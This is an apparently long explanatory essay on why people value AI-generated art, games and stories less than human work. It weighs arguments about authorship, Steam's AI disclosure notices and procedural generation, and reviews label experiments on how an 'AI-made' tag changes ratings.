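Some people value art mainly as a way for one person to reach another. Gregory Conti, a political theorist writing in Compact, asks readers to imagine finding letters by a dead grandmother and then learning that she somehow had access to Gemini, Google's AI model. They could no longer be sure that the words were hers, and so would lose their access to a real person. Better writing would not restore that access, and neither would learning that she had spent hours on her prompts, so the problem is not a lack of effort.

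Experimental evidence suggests that people do see a human maker as part of what art is worth. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made paintings randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. Dolan (2023) reports in *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* that the label affected judgements of meaning and worth more than judgements of beauty. Bellaiche concluded that people think AI can make a pretty picture but doubt that it can communicate much. He and his co-authors also report in *Humans versus AI* that people liked a painting labelled as AI-made more when they could find a story in it. These viewers may have been supplying a message where they assumed the maker had none, though a correlation cannot establish this.

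Whether a person is communicating through a work matters much less when the audience isn't looking for a message. People care who wrote a memoir or a love song, but few video game players wonder what an artist meant by the gravel on a path. Someone who objects to AI art because no person is communicating through it should therefore object more to a generated story or main character than to generated gravel. Someone who objects equally to both probably has another reason, perhaps concern about consent or jobs.

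### Is the prompter an author?

Many people who use image generators do far more than type a single line of text, and some say this work makes them the artist. They often compare themselves to photographers, who also rely on a machine to form the image but get credit for choosing the subject, the angle and the best of many shots.

Defenders of AI art can also argue from appropriation art. Sherrie Levine, for example, photographed Walker Evans's photographs and exhibited the results as her own work. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) asks why such artists are authors when forgers are not. She answers that artists are ultimately responsible for the aims they pursue, whereas the nature of forgery settles a forger's main aims in advance. Irvin was not writing about AI, but on her account a prompter who decides what a picture is for could be its author without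 drawing any of it.

Opponents prefer to compare the prompter with a patron. A duke who orders a family portrait, insists on including his hunting dogs and rejects ten sketches has shaped the picture, but he did not paint it. The comparison is fair to someone who types a request and picks a result. Unlike the duke's portrait, however, the generated picture has no painter to credit, and it does not follow that the prompter deserves the credit instead. Perhaps nobody deserves credit for the lit window, just as nobody does for the shape of a piece of driftwood.

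Choosing among generated images gives a prompter little control on its own. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of Jason Allen's roughly 2,500 candidate images, because each answer can halve the number left. A painter probably makes more decisions than that in a morning. But a single choice can matter a great deal. Marcel Duchamp became famous for submitting a urinal to an exhibition in 1917, and people credit him with the idea, not with making the urinal. Prompters can likewise take credit for what they decided, but not for what the program filled in.

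The US Copyright Office, which refused to register the generated part of Allen's picture, divides the credit in much the same way. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had AI replace one region after another. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts but not the generated parts. The Office was deciding ownership rather than quality, but Dutton's question about what the artist did can also be answered in degrees. People who value human making can therefore accept a prompter as an author, and their objection should weaken as the prompter's control grows.

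### Artists who use AI as a material

Some artists go further and shape the generator itself. Anna Ridler photographed ten thousand tulips, labelled the photographs by hand and used them to train a generator of her own. In her video work *Mosaic Virus*, the stripes on the generated tulips change with the price of bitcoin. Ridler herself chose to compare bitcoin with the Dutch craze for striped tulips in the 1630s.

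Bianchi and colleagues write that using AI is now common among video and sound artists. They also describe a project in which musicologists and composers worked with computer scientists to complete Beethoven's unfinished Tenth Symphony. That case is harder than Ridler's because, although the team put in effort and had a clear intention, a listener who wants to hear from Beethoven cannot know which of the new bars he would have kept.

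Ridler's tulips in *Mosaic Virus* meet every condition of this view. She worked hard on them, chose their appearance for a reason, and used them to comment on speculation. She also took the training pictures herself, so the complaint about consent does not apply. Someone who rejects the work merely because a generator drew the petals needs a reason other than the wish for a human maker.

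## The view that the objection is about quality, or is a bias that will pass

Many defenders of AI art doubt that hostility to it has much to do with authorship or justice. Some think opponents are guessing, often sensibly, that AI art will be bad. Others think opponents are prejudiced or merely reacting to a new tool. These explanations compete, since a sensible guess about quality is not a prejudice. Opposition based on such a guess should last as long as the guess is accurate, while dislike of a new tool should fade even if the work never improves.

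### AI art as a sign of carelessness

A player can have good reason to skip a game with AI pictures even if she has no opinion about art or justice. She can look at screenshots and a trailer before choosing, but she has to guess about the ending and the bugs, and AI pictures can help her guess. Suppose a shop sells 100 games, half by careful developers and half by careless ones, and AI pictures appear in 10 of the careful developers' games and 30 of the careless developers' games. A game picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being careless work, but a game with AI pictures has a 75 percent chance.

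Some players do object to AI because of quality. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), three coders sorted 600 Steam reviews that mentioned AI. The main complaint was that AI material made a game look as if nobody had cared about it. Reviewers pointed to extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody seemed to have proofread. One did not mind the use of AI but thought someone should have checked the results. Others began to doubt the rest of the game, including parts that a person may well have made. The sample deliberately favoured negative reviews, so it is better evidence of how critics of AI reason than of how common they are.

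The coders disagreed most over reviews that said only "AI slop", because they could not tell whether the writer was judging quality or rejecting AI on principle. Much of what sounds like an objection to the process may therefore be a complaint about quality. But some reviewers who enjoyed a game still refused to recommend it because of its AI art. They had already played it, so an expectation of poor quality cannot explain their refusal.

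If people object to AI art because they expect the work to be poor, an AI label on a game should matter most before they buy it and much less once they have played it. A label should matter little for a picture they can judge at a glance, and praise from a trusted critic should largely cancel its effect. The label should also become less informative as careful developers take up AI. If 40 of 50 careful developers and 45 of 50 careless ones used it, a game with AI pictures would have only a 53 percent chance of coming from a careless developer. About half of new Steam releases now disclose AI use, so the label may already be a worse guide to quality than it was in 2024.

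### Marking down an identical work

Many orchestras have held auditions behind a screen, so that the judges hear the music without seeing the player. Suppose a judge praises a violinist and then lowers his mark when he learns that she is a woman. Few people would accept his reply that he is entitled to care who is playing. Someone who marks down a picture after reading an AI label can seem to be doing the same thing:

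1. Two pictures are identical, but a person made one and a program made the other.
2. A fair judge gives equal marks to equally good pictures.
3. What kind of maker a picture had makes no difference to how good it is.
4. So a judge who marks one down because a program made it is prejudiced.

Dutton would reject line 3, because he thought the quality of a work depends partly on what its maker achieved. This would justify some lower marks but not others. A viewer who learns that a program made the harbour picture may have good reason to stop calling it restrained, but not to find its colours duller. If she does find them duller, the label has probably changed what she sees.

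Game levels offer a similar test, since players can judge whether a level is fun without knowing who made it. In Bazzaz and Cooper's *Playing the Imitation Game* (2026), people played levels of Super Mario Bros. and the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban without being told who had made them. Their guesses about the maker were barely better than chance, yet they found levels less fun and more frustrating when they believed AI had made them. This may reflect prejudice, or players may have guessed that AI made a level because they found it frustrating. Only randomly assigned labels, like those in Horton's experiments, could rule out the second explanation.

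The comparison with the violinist also has a weakness. The judge wrongs her, whereas nobody can wrong Midjourney by disliking its pictures. If the prejudice has victims, they are people, such as a prompter who worked hard or a human illustrator whom viewers wrongly suspect of using AI.

If prejudice explains the hostility, people should rate AI art lower for beauty and fun as well as for skill and meaning, even when they can inspect the whole work. They should also react much the same when told that the artists in the training set were paid or that the prompter worked on the picture for weeks.

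### Photography and the fear of new tools

In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for painters too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies. Three years later Ingres and other French painters signed a protest against treating photographs as art. Museums now collect photographs, and few people object.

People who expect hostility to AI art to fade can explain why critics came to accept photography as art. Critics first judged photographs by the standards of painting, by which the camera had simply removed the work. Over time they learned to notice the decisions photographers make. On this account, people who now see only that a generator does the drawing for its user will learn to notice what good prompters do.

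Simon Davis, the founder of the games company GOAT Gaming, made a more recent comparison at a conference covered in *The best way to manage gamer unease about generative AI* (Hult, 2025). He predicted that AI would become an established part of games, as paid extra content did after outrage online. This precedent is discouraging for players, because many of them buy extra content and still resent it. A few of the Steam reviewers studied by Bazzaz and Cooper provide better evidence that AI is becoming ordinary, since they complained that developers had not used it. One thought AI could have fixed a game's bad translation in two hours.

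Photography is a convenient example for the view that opposition will pass, because it came to be accepted. But people do not always get used to a process once it becomes common. Opposition to keeping hens in small cages grew during the decades when such cages were standard. Audiences also still cared how a picture was made after they accepted photography, and a photograph entered in a watercolour competition would still be disqualified. AI pictures could likewise become a respected category while most people went on caring whether a picture was made with AI.

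If the hostility is a reaction to novelty, it should fall from year to year and be weakest among people who grew up with generators. But generators are also improving, so a fall could come from familiarity or from better pictures. To separate the two, researchers could show the same AI pictures from 2022 to new groups of people every year, with and without an AI label. If the label's effect shrank, familiarity would be the better explanation, because the pictures would not have changed.

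### Procedural generation and *No Man's Sky*

Game developers had a similar dispute over procedural generation, the older practice of using hand-written rules to build levels, maps or items automatically. *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984) used it to fit large worlds into very little memory. *Elite*'s designers could have offered 282 trillion galaxies, but the game had 2,048 planets. A 2003 Guardian account explained that so many galaxies would "rub the player's nose in the artificiality" of the game. *We've Run Out Of Planets*, a talk by the games researcher Cook about a game whose makers took the opposite course, quotes this account.

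That game was *No Man's Sky*, which the small studio Hello Games released in August 2016 with more than 18 quintillion planets. Some of the complaints about it closely resemble today's complaints about AI. In Critics at Large's *Vaulting Ambition* (2016), Justin Cummings, himself a game developer, wrote that the computer-made worlds lacked "the fundamental quality of intentional design". Outcyders' *No Man's Sky Review* said the game's main weakness was that it "has no soul", and blamed this on the lack of hand-crafted planets.

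Players had other reasons to be angry. According to TechSpot (2024), the game launched full of bugs and without promised features such as multiplayer. The number of people playing at once on Steam fell below 1,000. Hello Games spent the following years fixing and expanding the game. Its Steam rating rose from "Overwhelmingly Negative" to "Mixed" after two years, "Mostly Positive" in 2021 and "Very Positive" in November 2024. By then, just over 80 percent of its more than 245,000 reviews were favourable, according to PCGamesN's *After eight long years, No Man's Sky Steam reviews are finally great* (2024).

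Rules still generated the planets, so most of these reviewers evidently had no fixed objection to that process. Cummings's complaint also seems to be about quality. He admired the technology, but found the planets hard to tell apart and thought the game lacked a goal. Still, the people who praised the game in 2024 may not be the same people who called it soulless in 2016. The complaint also hasn't disappeared. Willison (2025) quotes Felix Nolan, who dismissed another game's world as "heartless, procedurally generated slop" because the things in an open world should have been "made by someone for a reason".

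Cook thought developers had become obsessed with size. He pointed out that a map in the strategy game *Civilization* can have 4,368 tiles, each of one of eight types. That allows 8 to the power of 4,368 maps, a number with 3,945 digits, while the number of planets in *No Man's Sky* has only 20 digits. Yet nobody would call *Civilization* the more varied game, because most of those maps would differ in ways that no player would notice. The same point applies to Davis's boast that his team could make 25 million characters with AI.

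In a later paper, *Game Design Is Generative Design*, Cook (2025) argued that designing a game and designing a system that generates things are the same activity. Card games, for example, have always relied on a shuffled deck. In a dungeon game like *Rogue*, new levels stop players from memorising the way through, so they must learn to handle whatever comes. Cook surveyed 261 players and 126 designers, and the words they most often associated with procedural generation included "random", "infinite" and "replayability". These words describe what a game is like to play rather than how cheap it was to make. Bazzaz and Cooper build on his work to argue that procedural generation won acceptance because it served play.

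If they are right, players should accept AI where it gives them something that no artist or writer could have prepared, and resent it where it only saves the developer money. Some reviews fit this prediction. One player praised a storytelling game in which AI plays an arrogant king who mocks players' dull stories. A writer could not have scripted the king's replies because players make up the stories as they play. But a generated portrait on the king's wall would give players nothing that a painted one would not.

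### Where the precedent fails

The makers of *No Man's Sky* wrote rules for its planets instead of training a program on millions of other people's pictures, so no artist could complain that they had taken work without consent. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *To understand the future of generative AI, we need better language*, Cook calls models such as Midjourney "heavy" because developers trained them on billions of items scraped from the internet. "Light" models, which are closer to procedural generation, learn from small collections gathered by hand.

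Another difference is the effect on jobs, since no studio could have paid artists to paint 18 quintillion planets. But developers have always used procedural generation partly to save money. Cook mentions SpeedTree, a program that environment artists have used for more than twenty years to produce trees. Someone might otherwise have been paid to make some of those trees. However, artists operate SpeedTree themselves, whereas a developer can use an image generator instead of hiring an artist.

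Players also learn about the two technologies in different ways. On Steam, they vote to give games the "Procedural Generation" tag, and many treat it as a recommendation. They learn about generative AI from a notice that the developer has to write, or from visible errors such as a hand with six fingers. The recovery of *No Man's Sky* is therefore decent evidence that players can forgive automatic generation. But we can learn almost nothing from it about people who object to AI because of consent or jobs, since neither was much of an issue in 2016.

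### Tim Sweeney's case against AI notices

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thinks Steam should not make developers disclose their use of AI. Epic has an interest in this because it uses AI in its game *Fortnite* and runs a store that competes with Steam. In 2025 Sweeney said the disclosures "make no sense" because AI would be involved in "nearly all future production". He thought they were as arbitrary as a notice about a game's programming language.

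By June 2026 he was stressing the harm to developers. He called the notice a "Scarlet Letter" that made success "much, much, much harder", according to Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*. He argued in GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's AI disclosure is "unfair to developers"* that the notice was unfair to people who use AI to make good games, because it associates AI with bad ones. In October he said that Valve, which owns Steam, was forcing developers to write a "political statement" for a "hate mob" to use against them, according to McFerran (2026), in *Epic's Tim Sweeney Doesn't Think Gamers Have a Right to Know*. He said that age ratings help parents choose, but that AI notices are as partisan as compulsory political essays. He added that the notices might cost developers more than the 30 percent of sales that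 Valve already takes, which would require them to drive away roughly three in ten buyers.

Sweeney's arguments are hard to reconcile, because the notices would do no damage if players cared as little about AI as they do about programming languages. He also asked whether Valve should make developers list their party if many players disliked Democrats or Republicans. This comparison is better, because it allows for a fact that is irrelevant to a game but still ruins its sales. But unlike a developer's vote, the AI material that Steam's notice covers is part of the game.

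The usual reply is that buyers may ask for information they care about. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell say players should be told about AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). David Goldfarb, who worked on the *Battlefield* games, agreed that customers have a right to know what they are buying. He noted that players had bought *Arc Raiders* despite its use of AI, and called talk of a hate mob far-fetched. But he was unsure whether disclosure notices hurt small teams that need AI to survive, according to 薯泥's *Epic執行長批Steam強制揭露AI影響開發者生計 Valve多年來阻礙遊戲業發展* (2026).

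Kysar's defence of process preferences supports this reply, but he also wanted the law to guard against prejudice. The case for the notices therefore depends on why players want them. If AI is a sign of careless work, a notice helps buyers, though it is unfair to careful developers who use AI. If players are worried about consent, they need a more detailed notice than Steam requires, one that identifies the generator and its training data. Sweeney's comparison with party politics works only if the objection is a prejudice.

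Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI lowered people's trust in the user. Being exposed by someone else lowered it further. Davis, who is as keen on AI as Sweeney, advises developers to be direct about it and says his own company has met little backlash. Abolishing the notices might not protect developers for long, because studios that avoid AI would advertise the fact and players would suspect the studios that kept quiet of using it.

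## Does an AI label lower the value of the same work?

When Tim Sweeney complained about Steam's notices, he assumed that people think less of a work once they learn that AI helped to make it. Psychologists have tested this dozens of times, mostly with pictures, and have usually found it to be true. The effect tends to be modest, and it is larger when people judge a work's meaning or price than when they judge its beauty. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

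### How a label experiment works

Suppose a researcher shows 200 people the same picture of a harbour. Half of them, chosen at random, read that a human artist painted it, and the other half read that an AI created it. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in taste and mood. Everyone then rates the picture from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.0 under the human label and 4.6 under the AI label.

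Experiments use different scales, so researchers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual marks spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 1.3, the standardised difference is 0.4 divided by 1.3, or about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If the marks follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher mark than a random person from the AI-label group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect.

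Even 200 people are barely enough to detect a gap of this size, because the margin of error is about 0.36 points either way. This makes conflicting results likely, and *Humans versus AI* lists several experiments that found little or no difference.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by asking each person to rate many pictures, half under each label. A harsh rater is harsh under both labels, so the harshness cancels out. In the first of six experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Blaine Horton and colleagues used this design with 28 images. Their 119 participants rated the images on eight qualities, and the AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

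Horton and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.51, which is good evidence that the label had a consistent effect, but not that it had a large one. Judging by their figures, they divided the average gap of 0.18 points by how much the gap varied from person to person, about 0.36 points. Dividing it by the spread of the marks themselves, 1.3 points, would give only 0.14, less than the 0.3 in the harbour example.

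### The average effect

The broadest evidence on pictures is a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij (2025), *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which combines the results of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. The experiments compared people's responses to art labeled as AI-made with their responses to art labeled as human-made or not labeled at all. De Rooij extracted 191 effect sizes, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*.

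He grouped the effects by the kind of judgement involved. Across 26 studies, the AI label had a moderate negative effect, on average, on judgements about meaning, which included creativity, profundity and the maker's skill. The effect on feelings and preferences, such as finding a picture beautiful or liking it, was small across 27 studies. It was also small for basic visual judgements, such as how colourful a picture looks, but only six studies measured these.

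Denis Dutton's view of achievement could justify lower ratings for the meaning of works labelled as AI-made, but not for their colour. The lower colour ratings are therefore the clearest sign of prejudice in the meta-analysis. However, some people may have seen the colours no differently and marked them down because they disliked the whole picture. Asking viewers to match the colours to paint samples would help show whether the label changes how they see them.

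The results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Older participants reacted more strongly against AI than younger ones, and online experiments found more bias than those in laboratories or galleries. The AI label lowered judgements of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones, but it lowered emotional connection more.

De Rooij thinks the resistance may be temporary, as it was with photography. The age difference is weak support for this, since people who are 20 today may come to care more about human art as they get older. Moreover, *Humans versus AI*, by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, found no significant link between age and the size of the label effect.

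### Liking, meaning and price

Bellaiche and colleagues used the same 30 AI paintings, randomly labelled, in both experiments. Half were abstract and half showed recognisable things. After exclusions, the first experiment had 149 participants and the second had 148. The table shows the advantage of the human label as a standardised difference for the first experiment and in points on a five-point scale for the second.

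| Judgement | First experiment (standardised) | Second experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Worth in money | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The label therefore mattered more than twice as much for worth as for beauty. But the answer to "How much money would this work be worth?" depends partly on what other people would pay. Someone who values AI and human paintings equally may still expect collectors to pay less for the AI painting.

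Horton and colleagues found a far larger effect on price in their last experiment, which had 527 participants. The AI label cut the estimated value of a painting by 62 percent and the estimated time needed to make it by 77 percent. Many sellers charge for their time, so participants may have lowered the price because they thought the work was quick rather than out of hostility to AI.

### Perceived effort

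The effort heuristic is an obvious explanation for the label effect, because AI seems to make pictures with little effort. Bellaiche and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by asking viewers how much effort each painting had taken. They also asked how easily viewers could imagine a story in it. Viewers rated paintings lower on both when they were labeled as AI-made.

The researchers then compared paintings with similar scores for effort, story, emotion and personal meaning. Among those that seemed to have taken the most effort, people preferred the ones labeled as human-made. Among those that seemed to have taken less effort, they slightly preferred the ones labeled as AI-made. Bellaiche and colleagues suggest that the effort heuristic may apply only to human work.

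This conclusion is doubtful because the label itself changed the effort scores. If people assume that AI works quickly, an AI-labeled painting has to look more elaborate to get the same score. Paintings with equal scores are then not equally good, and assigning the labels at random does not correct for this. The same problem affects the finding that a story helped AI-labeled paintings more.

A better test changes what people believe about the effort. In one study from *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues told 60 students in China about "SuperPainter", an invented program that took four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students then rated 78 paintings labelled as the work of human artists, an ordinary AI or SuperPainter.

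The students thought that SuperPainter put in more effort than the ordinary AI but less than the humans, and their ratings for creativity, beauty and refinement followed the same order. However, they did not like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than the ordinary AI's. SuperPainter's higher ratings over the ordinary AI may not be due to perceived effort, because the students could also have assumed that a program that cost 500 million yuan was better.

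*Humans versus AI* describes an earlier experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues that showed people videos of robots physically making art, instead of using invented budgets. The videos reduced the bias against the robots' work. They may have made the effort visible, but they may also have made the robots seem more like people.

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, about signs of human effort. It found that 72.9 percent said they would pay more for human-made work, and 64.3 percent agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth or a personal touch. Respondents most often recognised videos of the creative process as a sign of effort. But the survey did not randomly assign labels to the same works, and nobody had to spend any money, so it shows what these people say they value but cannot establish that effort causes the preference.

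### Threat and human uniqueness

Other researchers think people value AI-labelled art less because they are defending human status. Kobe Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Humankind*, reported four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

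The defensive explanation predicts this link, but there is also a simpler explanation. People who sincerely believe that machines cannot be creative should, to be consistent, rate a machine's picture low for creativity. Their belief may be wrong, but they don't need to feel threatened to rate the picture that way.

Zhang and colleagues told 120 students that an illustration company was considering buying an AI model. To make AI seem like a threat, they told half the students that the company would consider cutting artists' jobs if the model did well. The other half read that the model would reduce the artists' workload. All the students then chose between paintings labelled as the work of the company's artists and paintings labelled as AI-made. Both groups chose the artists' paintings more often, and the preference was stronger among students who had read about job cuts.

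Zhang and colleagues conclude that a sense of threat increases the bias. But the students who read about job cuts had been told that their choices were part of the company's test, so they may have thought the AI paintings were better and voted against them anyway to protect the artists. This would be a process objection about jobs and would not require them to see the paintings differently.

In another of the studies, 102 students rated possible uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Some of them saw labels attributing half the ideas to AI and half to people. The labels made no significant difference to how novel or useful the ideas seemed, though the evidence for no effect is moderate for usefulness and weak for novelty. This suggests that people do not mark down everything with an AI label. It fits the view that they want something from art that they do not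 want from practical ideas.

Studies differ on whether people's general attitudes to AI affect this bias. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, with 60 students, those who viewed AI more favourably showed less bias. Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of profundity and worth. Horton and colleagues, however, found that people marked AI art down whatever they thought of AI. Zhang's result is less certain because each painting kept the same label for every student. Other people had rated the two sets of paintings about equally without labels, which helps, but assigning the labels at random would have been safer.

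Those 60 students were about 21 on average and rated the paintings in a laboratory. They gave clearly higher ratings on all four questions to paintings labeled as human-made, even though De Rooij's results suggest that young people in a laboratory would show little bias.

### Comparison with human work

An AI label may lower a work's value more when people can compare it with a human label. Horton and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by dividing 415 people into three groups. One group saw 28 images with no labels. Another was told that AI had made all of them, and the last was told that AI had made some, but not which ones.

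Compared with people who saw no labels, people who thought AI had made every image still rated the images as less skilful and less expensive. But many of the differences found in the first experiment, such as those in complexity and colourfulness, were no longer significant. The AI label also made people less likely to call the images art, although 87 percent of those who saw it still considered the vast majority of the images art.

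In three later experiments, with 405, 789 and 709 people, participants rated two paintings one after the other. They rated a second painting labeled as human-made more highly if the first was labeled as AI-made than if the first was also labeled as human-made.

An experiment that shows every participant both labels can exaggerate how much an AI label lowers a work's value, because part of the gap comes from the human label raising it. Bellaiche and colleagues accept that one could just as reasonably call their result a bias in favour of humans. This effect could help illustrators, since a shop that labels its AI prints may make the hand-drawn ones beside them more attractive.

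### Working with AI

In their last experiment, Horton and colleagues told participants that an artist named Avery Taylor had made a painting together with an AI program. On average, participants rated this painting below one labelled as human-made and above one labelled as AI-made. They credited Taylor with 54 percent of the work if they had just seen an AI painting, but only 37 percent if they had just seen a human painting.

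Experiments with writing found that people gave no partial credit for work a person made with AI, although those who value human making would be expected to. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that readers judged a story just as harshly when they believed a person had used AI as a tool as when they believed AI had written it alone.

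The difference may come from the study design, the medium, or both. Horton's participants saw two paintings with different labels, which encouraged them to rank the makers, while Raj's readers rated a single text. With writing, a reader who hears that the writer used AI cannot tell which sentences the writer chose, and may distrust all of them.

### Stories

Raj, Berg and Seamans mostly used poems and stories by ChatGPT. They told some readers that AI had written the text and others that a person had. They tried many ways to remove the label effect, including changing the narrator's point of view, replacing human characters with aliens or robots, and giving the AI a name and a gender, but none reliably worked. The best explanation they found was that readers saw the writing as less authentic.

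The AI label had a persistent but small effect, lowering ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That would reduce a mark of 5.0 to about 4.7. An effect this small is easy to miss, and Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, at first found no meaningful effect on short stories.

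"Authentic" can also mean several things. A reader may call a story inauthentic because nobody lived through anything like it, or because the prose sounds false. Others may mean little more than that a person did not write it. Used that way, "inauthentic" only restates the AI label and does not explain why the label matters.

Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* describes a study by Haoran Chu in which people read stories by ChatGPT or a human author under labels that were sometimes false. Those who believed they were reading AI work felt less absorbed in the story and found more to disagree with. This may explain how a label can make the same story less enjoyable, since a reader who is looking for faults is less likely to become absorbed in it.

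These researchers all asked for opinions, but in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) also asked people to give up money and time. They recruited 654 Americans to read a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that Brown had written it and the rest that ChatGPT had.

Abel and Johnson stopped the story in the middle. They asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much would get the ending for the amount drawn, so readers had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them.

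Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, close to the harbour example. But they offered almost the same amount for the ending, a difference of 0.2 cents in an average offer of about 18 cents. Their typing time differed by about two seconds, and they spent nearly as long reading. Given the margin of error, an effect on offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations is unlikely.

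This is the strongest evidence here that a label can change what people think of a work without changing what they do. But the readers were already halfway through and may have wanted to know what happened next, whereas someone who objects to AI might never have started. The payment also went back to the researchers, so a reader who worried about writers' incomes could not help any writer by offering more. By contrast, people decide whether to buy a game before playing it, and their money goes to the developer.

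Raj and colleagues found much the same in one experiment, where readers could give up ten cents to read another text. The AI label did not significantly change how many did so.

### Music

Whether an AI label makes people like music less seems to depend on the style. In *AI Composer Bias* (2022), Daniel Shank and colleagues played people excerpts of electronic music and told them that a human or an AI had composed them. The label didn't affect how much people liked the excerpts. When the researchers repeated the test with classical music, listeners liked the same excerpts less if they believed an AI had composed them.

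Shank and colleagues suggested that electronic music already sounds like something an AI would make. If so, listeners may object to AI mainly in music they expect a person to have made. A general objection to AI training, concern about musicians losing their jobs, or a belief that AI music is bad would apply to electronic music too.

*Humans versus AI* also describes a study by Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues in which giving a music program human qualities made people more willing to accept it as a musician, which in turn made them like its music more. Raj and his co-authors found no reliable benefit from giving their AI human traits, so the effect may not extend from music to storytelling.

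### The lone AI artist

Many of these experiments describe an AI that makes art by itself. Horton and colleagues told people about a program "which imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". Even the program that worked with Avery Taylor was described as able to do this. The program Jason Allen used did not work by itself, and he needed at least 624 prompts to make his picture.

De Rooij told Dolan that this description may evoke fears of AI replacing artists and so provoke stronger reactions than real AI art would. He is right that it fits artists such as Anna Ridler badly, though it is more accurate for someone who types a one-line prompt and keeps the first result. An AI notice on a Steam page usually means that a human studio used AI for part of a game. The experiments on collaboration come closest to that case, but their results conflict on whether the human's share earns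 any credit.

Participants may also guess what a researcher is looking for. Bellaiche and colleagues asked after every painting whether its label had named a human or an AI. They did this to check that people had read the labels, but asking 30 times strongly hinted at what they were studying. Some people may then have given the answer they thought was expected, while others may have treated both labels alike to look fair.

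The effect is hard to explain entirely by participants guessing what a study is testing. The AI label lowered ratings even in Abel and Johnson's study, where each reader saw only one story and one label. Guessing is more likely to have inflated the results of studies where people saw both labels. De Rooij has funding to test the bias in museums and galleries, where people come to see art rather than to answer a researcher's questions.

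### From a label effect to an objection

The experiments rule out the idea that people dislike AI art only because of flaws they can see. Guesses about hidden flaws probably don't explain the results with paintings, but they might explain the lower marks for a story that stops halfway.

The labelling experiments give less support to the view that the objection to AI art is really about artists' consent. Horton and colleagues ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, years before artists began to protest against Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Few participants can have been thinking about artists' work being scraped for training, yet they rated pictures labelled as AI-made lower for skill and price. Complaints about training therefore did not create the label effect, though they may have strengthened it since.

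About 37 percent of Abel and Johnson's readers said they would pay more for a story by a human. Asked why, 81 percent of this group said that human writing is more meaningful, 64 percent cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33 percent had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. These are mostly objections to how the work was made, and many people evidently held more than one. But the readers gave these reasons after rating the story, so some may have been justifying a low rating.

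An average label effect also doesn't show whether many people have a mild dislike or a few have a strong one. In the harbour example, the 0.4-point gap could mean that everyone who saw the AI label took off 0.4 points, or that a tenth of them took off four points and the rest took off nothing.

The results of Horton and colleagues' first experiment fit mild dislike among many participants better than strong dislike among a few. If a tenth of the participants had accounted for the whole gap of 0.18 points, the gap would have varied from person to person by at least 0.54 points, but it varied by only about 0.36. Seven years later, Abel and Johnson found a more divided audience. Readers who said they valued human writing more rated the AI story half a standard deviation lower, while those who said they valued both equally showed no significant difference. A game publisher could probably ignore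 mild, widespread dislike, since a player who takes a fraction of a point off a game may still buy it. Stronger dislike among some players would be more worrying if it affected what they bought.

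## What happens when nobody says who made the work?

In the labelling experiments, researchers told participants whether a human or an AI had made each work. Most pictures online come without that information, or with a claim that nobody can check, so viewers have to guess. Opponents of AI art often act on this guess, called believed authorship, for example by skipping a game or accusing an illustrator of using AI. Such guesses are frequently wrong, and people tend to credit humans with the works they like.

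### The fifty-picture test

In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and asked readers whether a human or an AI had made each one. He explains how he chose them in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The 24 human works ranged from a panel from about 1435 to recent digital illustrations, and included paintings by Gauguin and Basquiat. The other 26 came from people who make pictures with AI. Alexander excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the glossy style that people associate with the generator DALL-E. He also avoided human pictures with obvious giveaways, such as readable text.

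The 11,123 people who took the test had a median score of 60 percent, when guessing would give 50. They thought a human had made 63 percent of the human pictures and 42 percent of the AI pictures. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, cite an online experiment with a similar result, in which 12,500 people around the world were right about 62 percent of the time.

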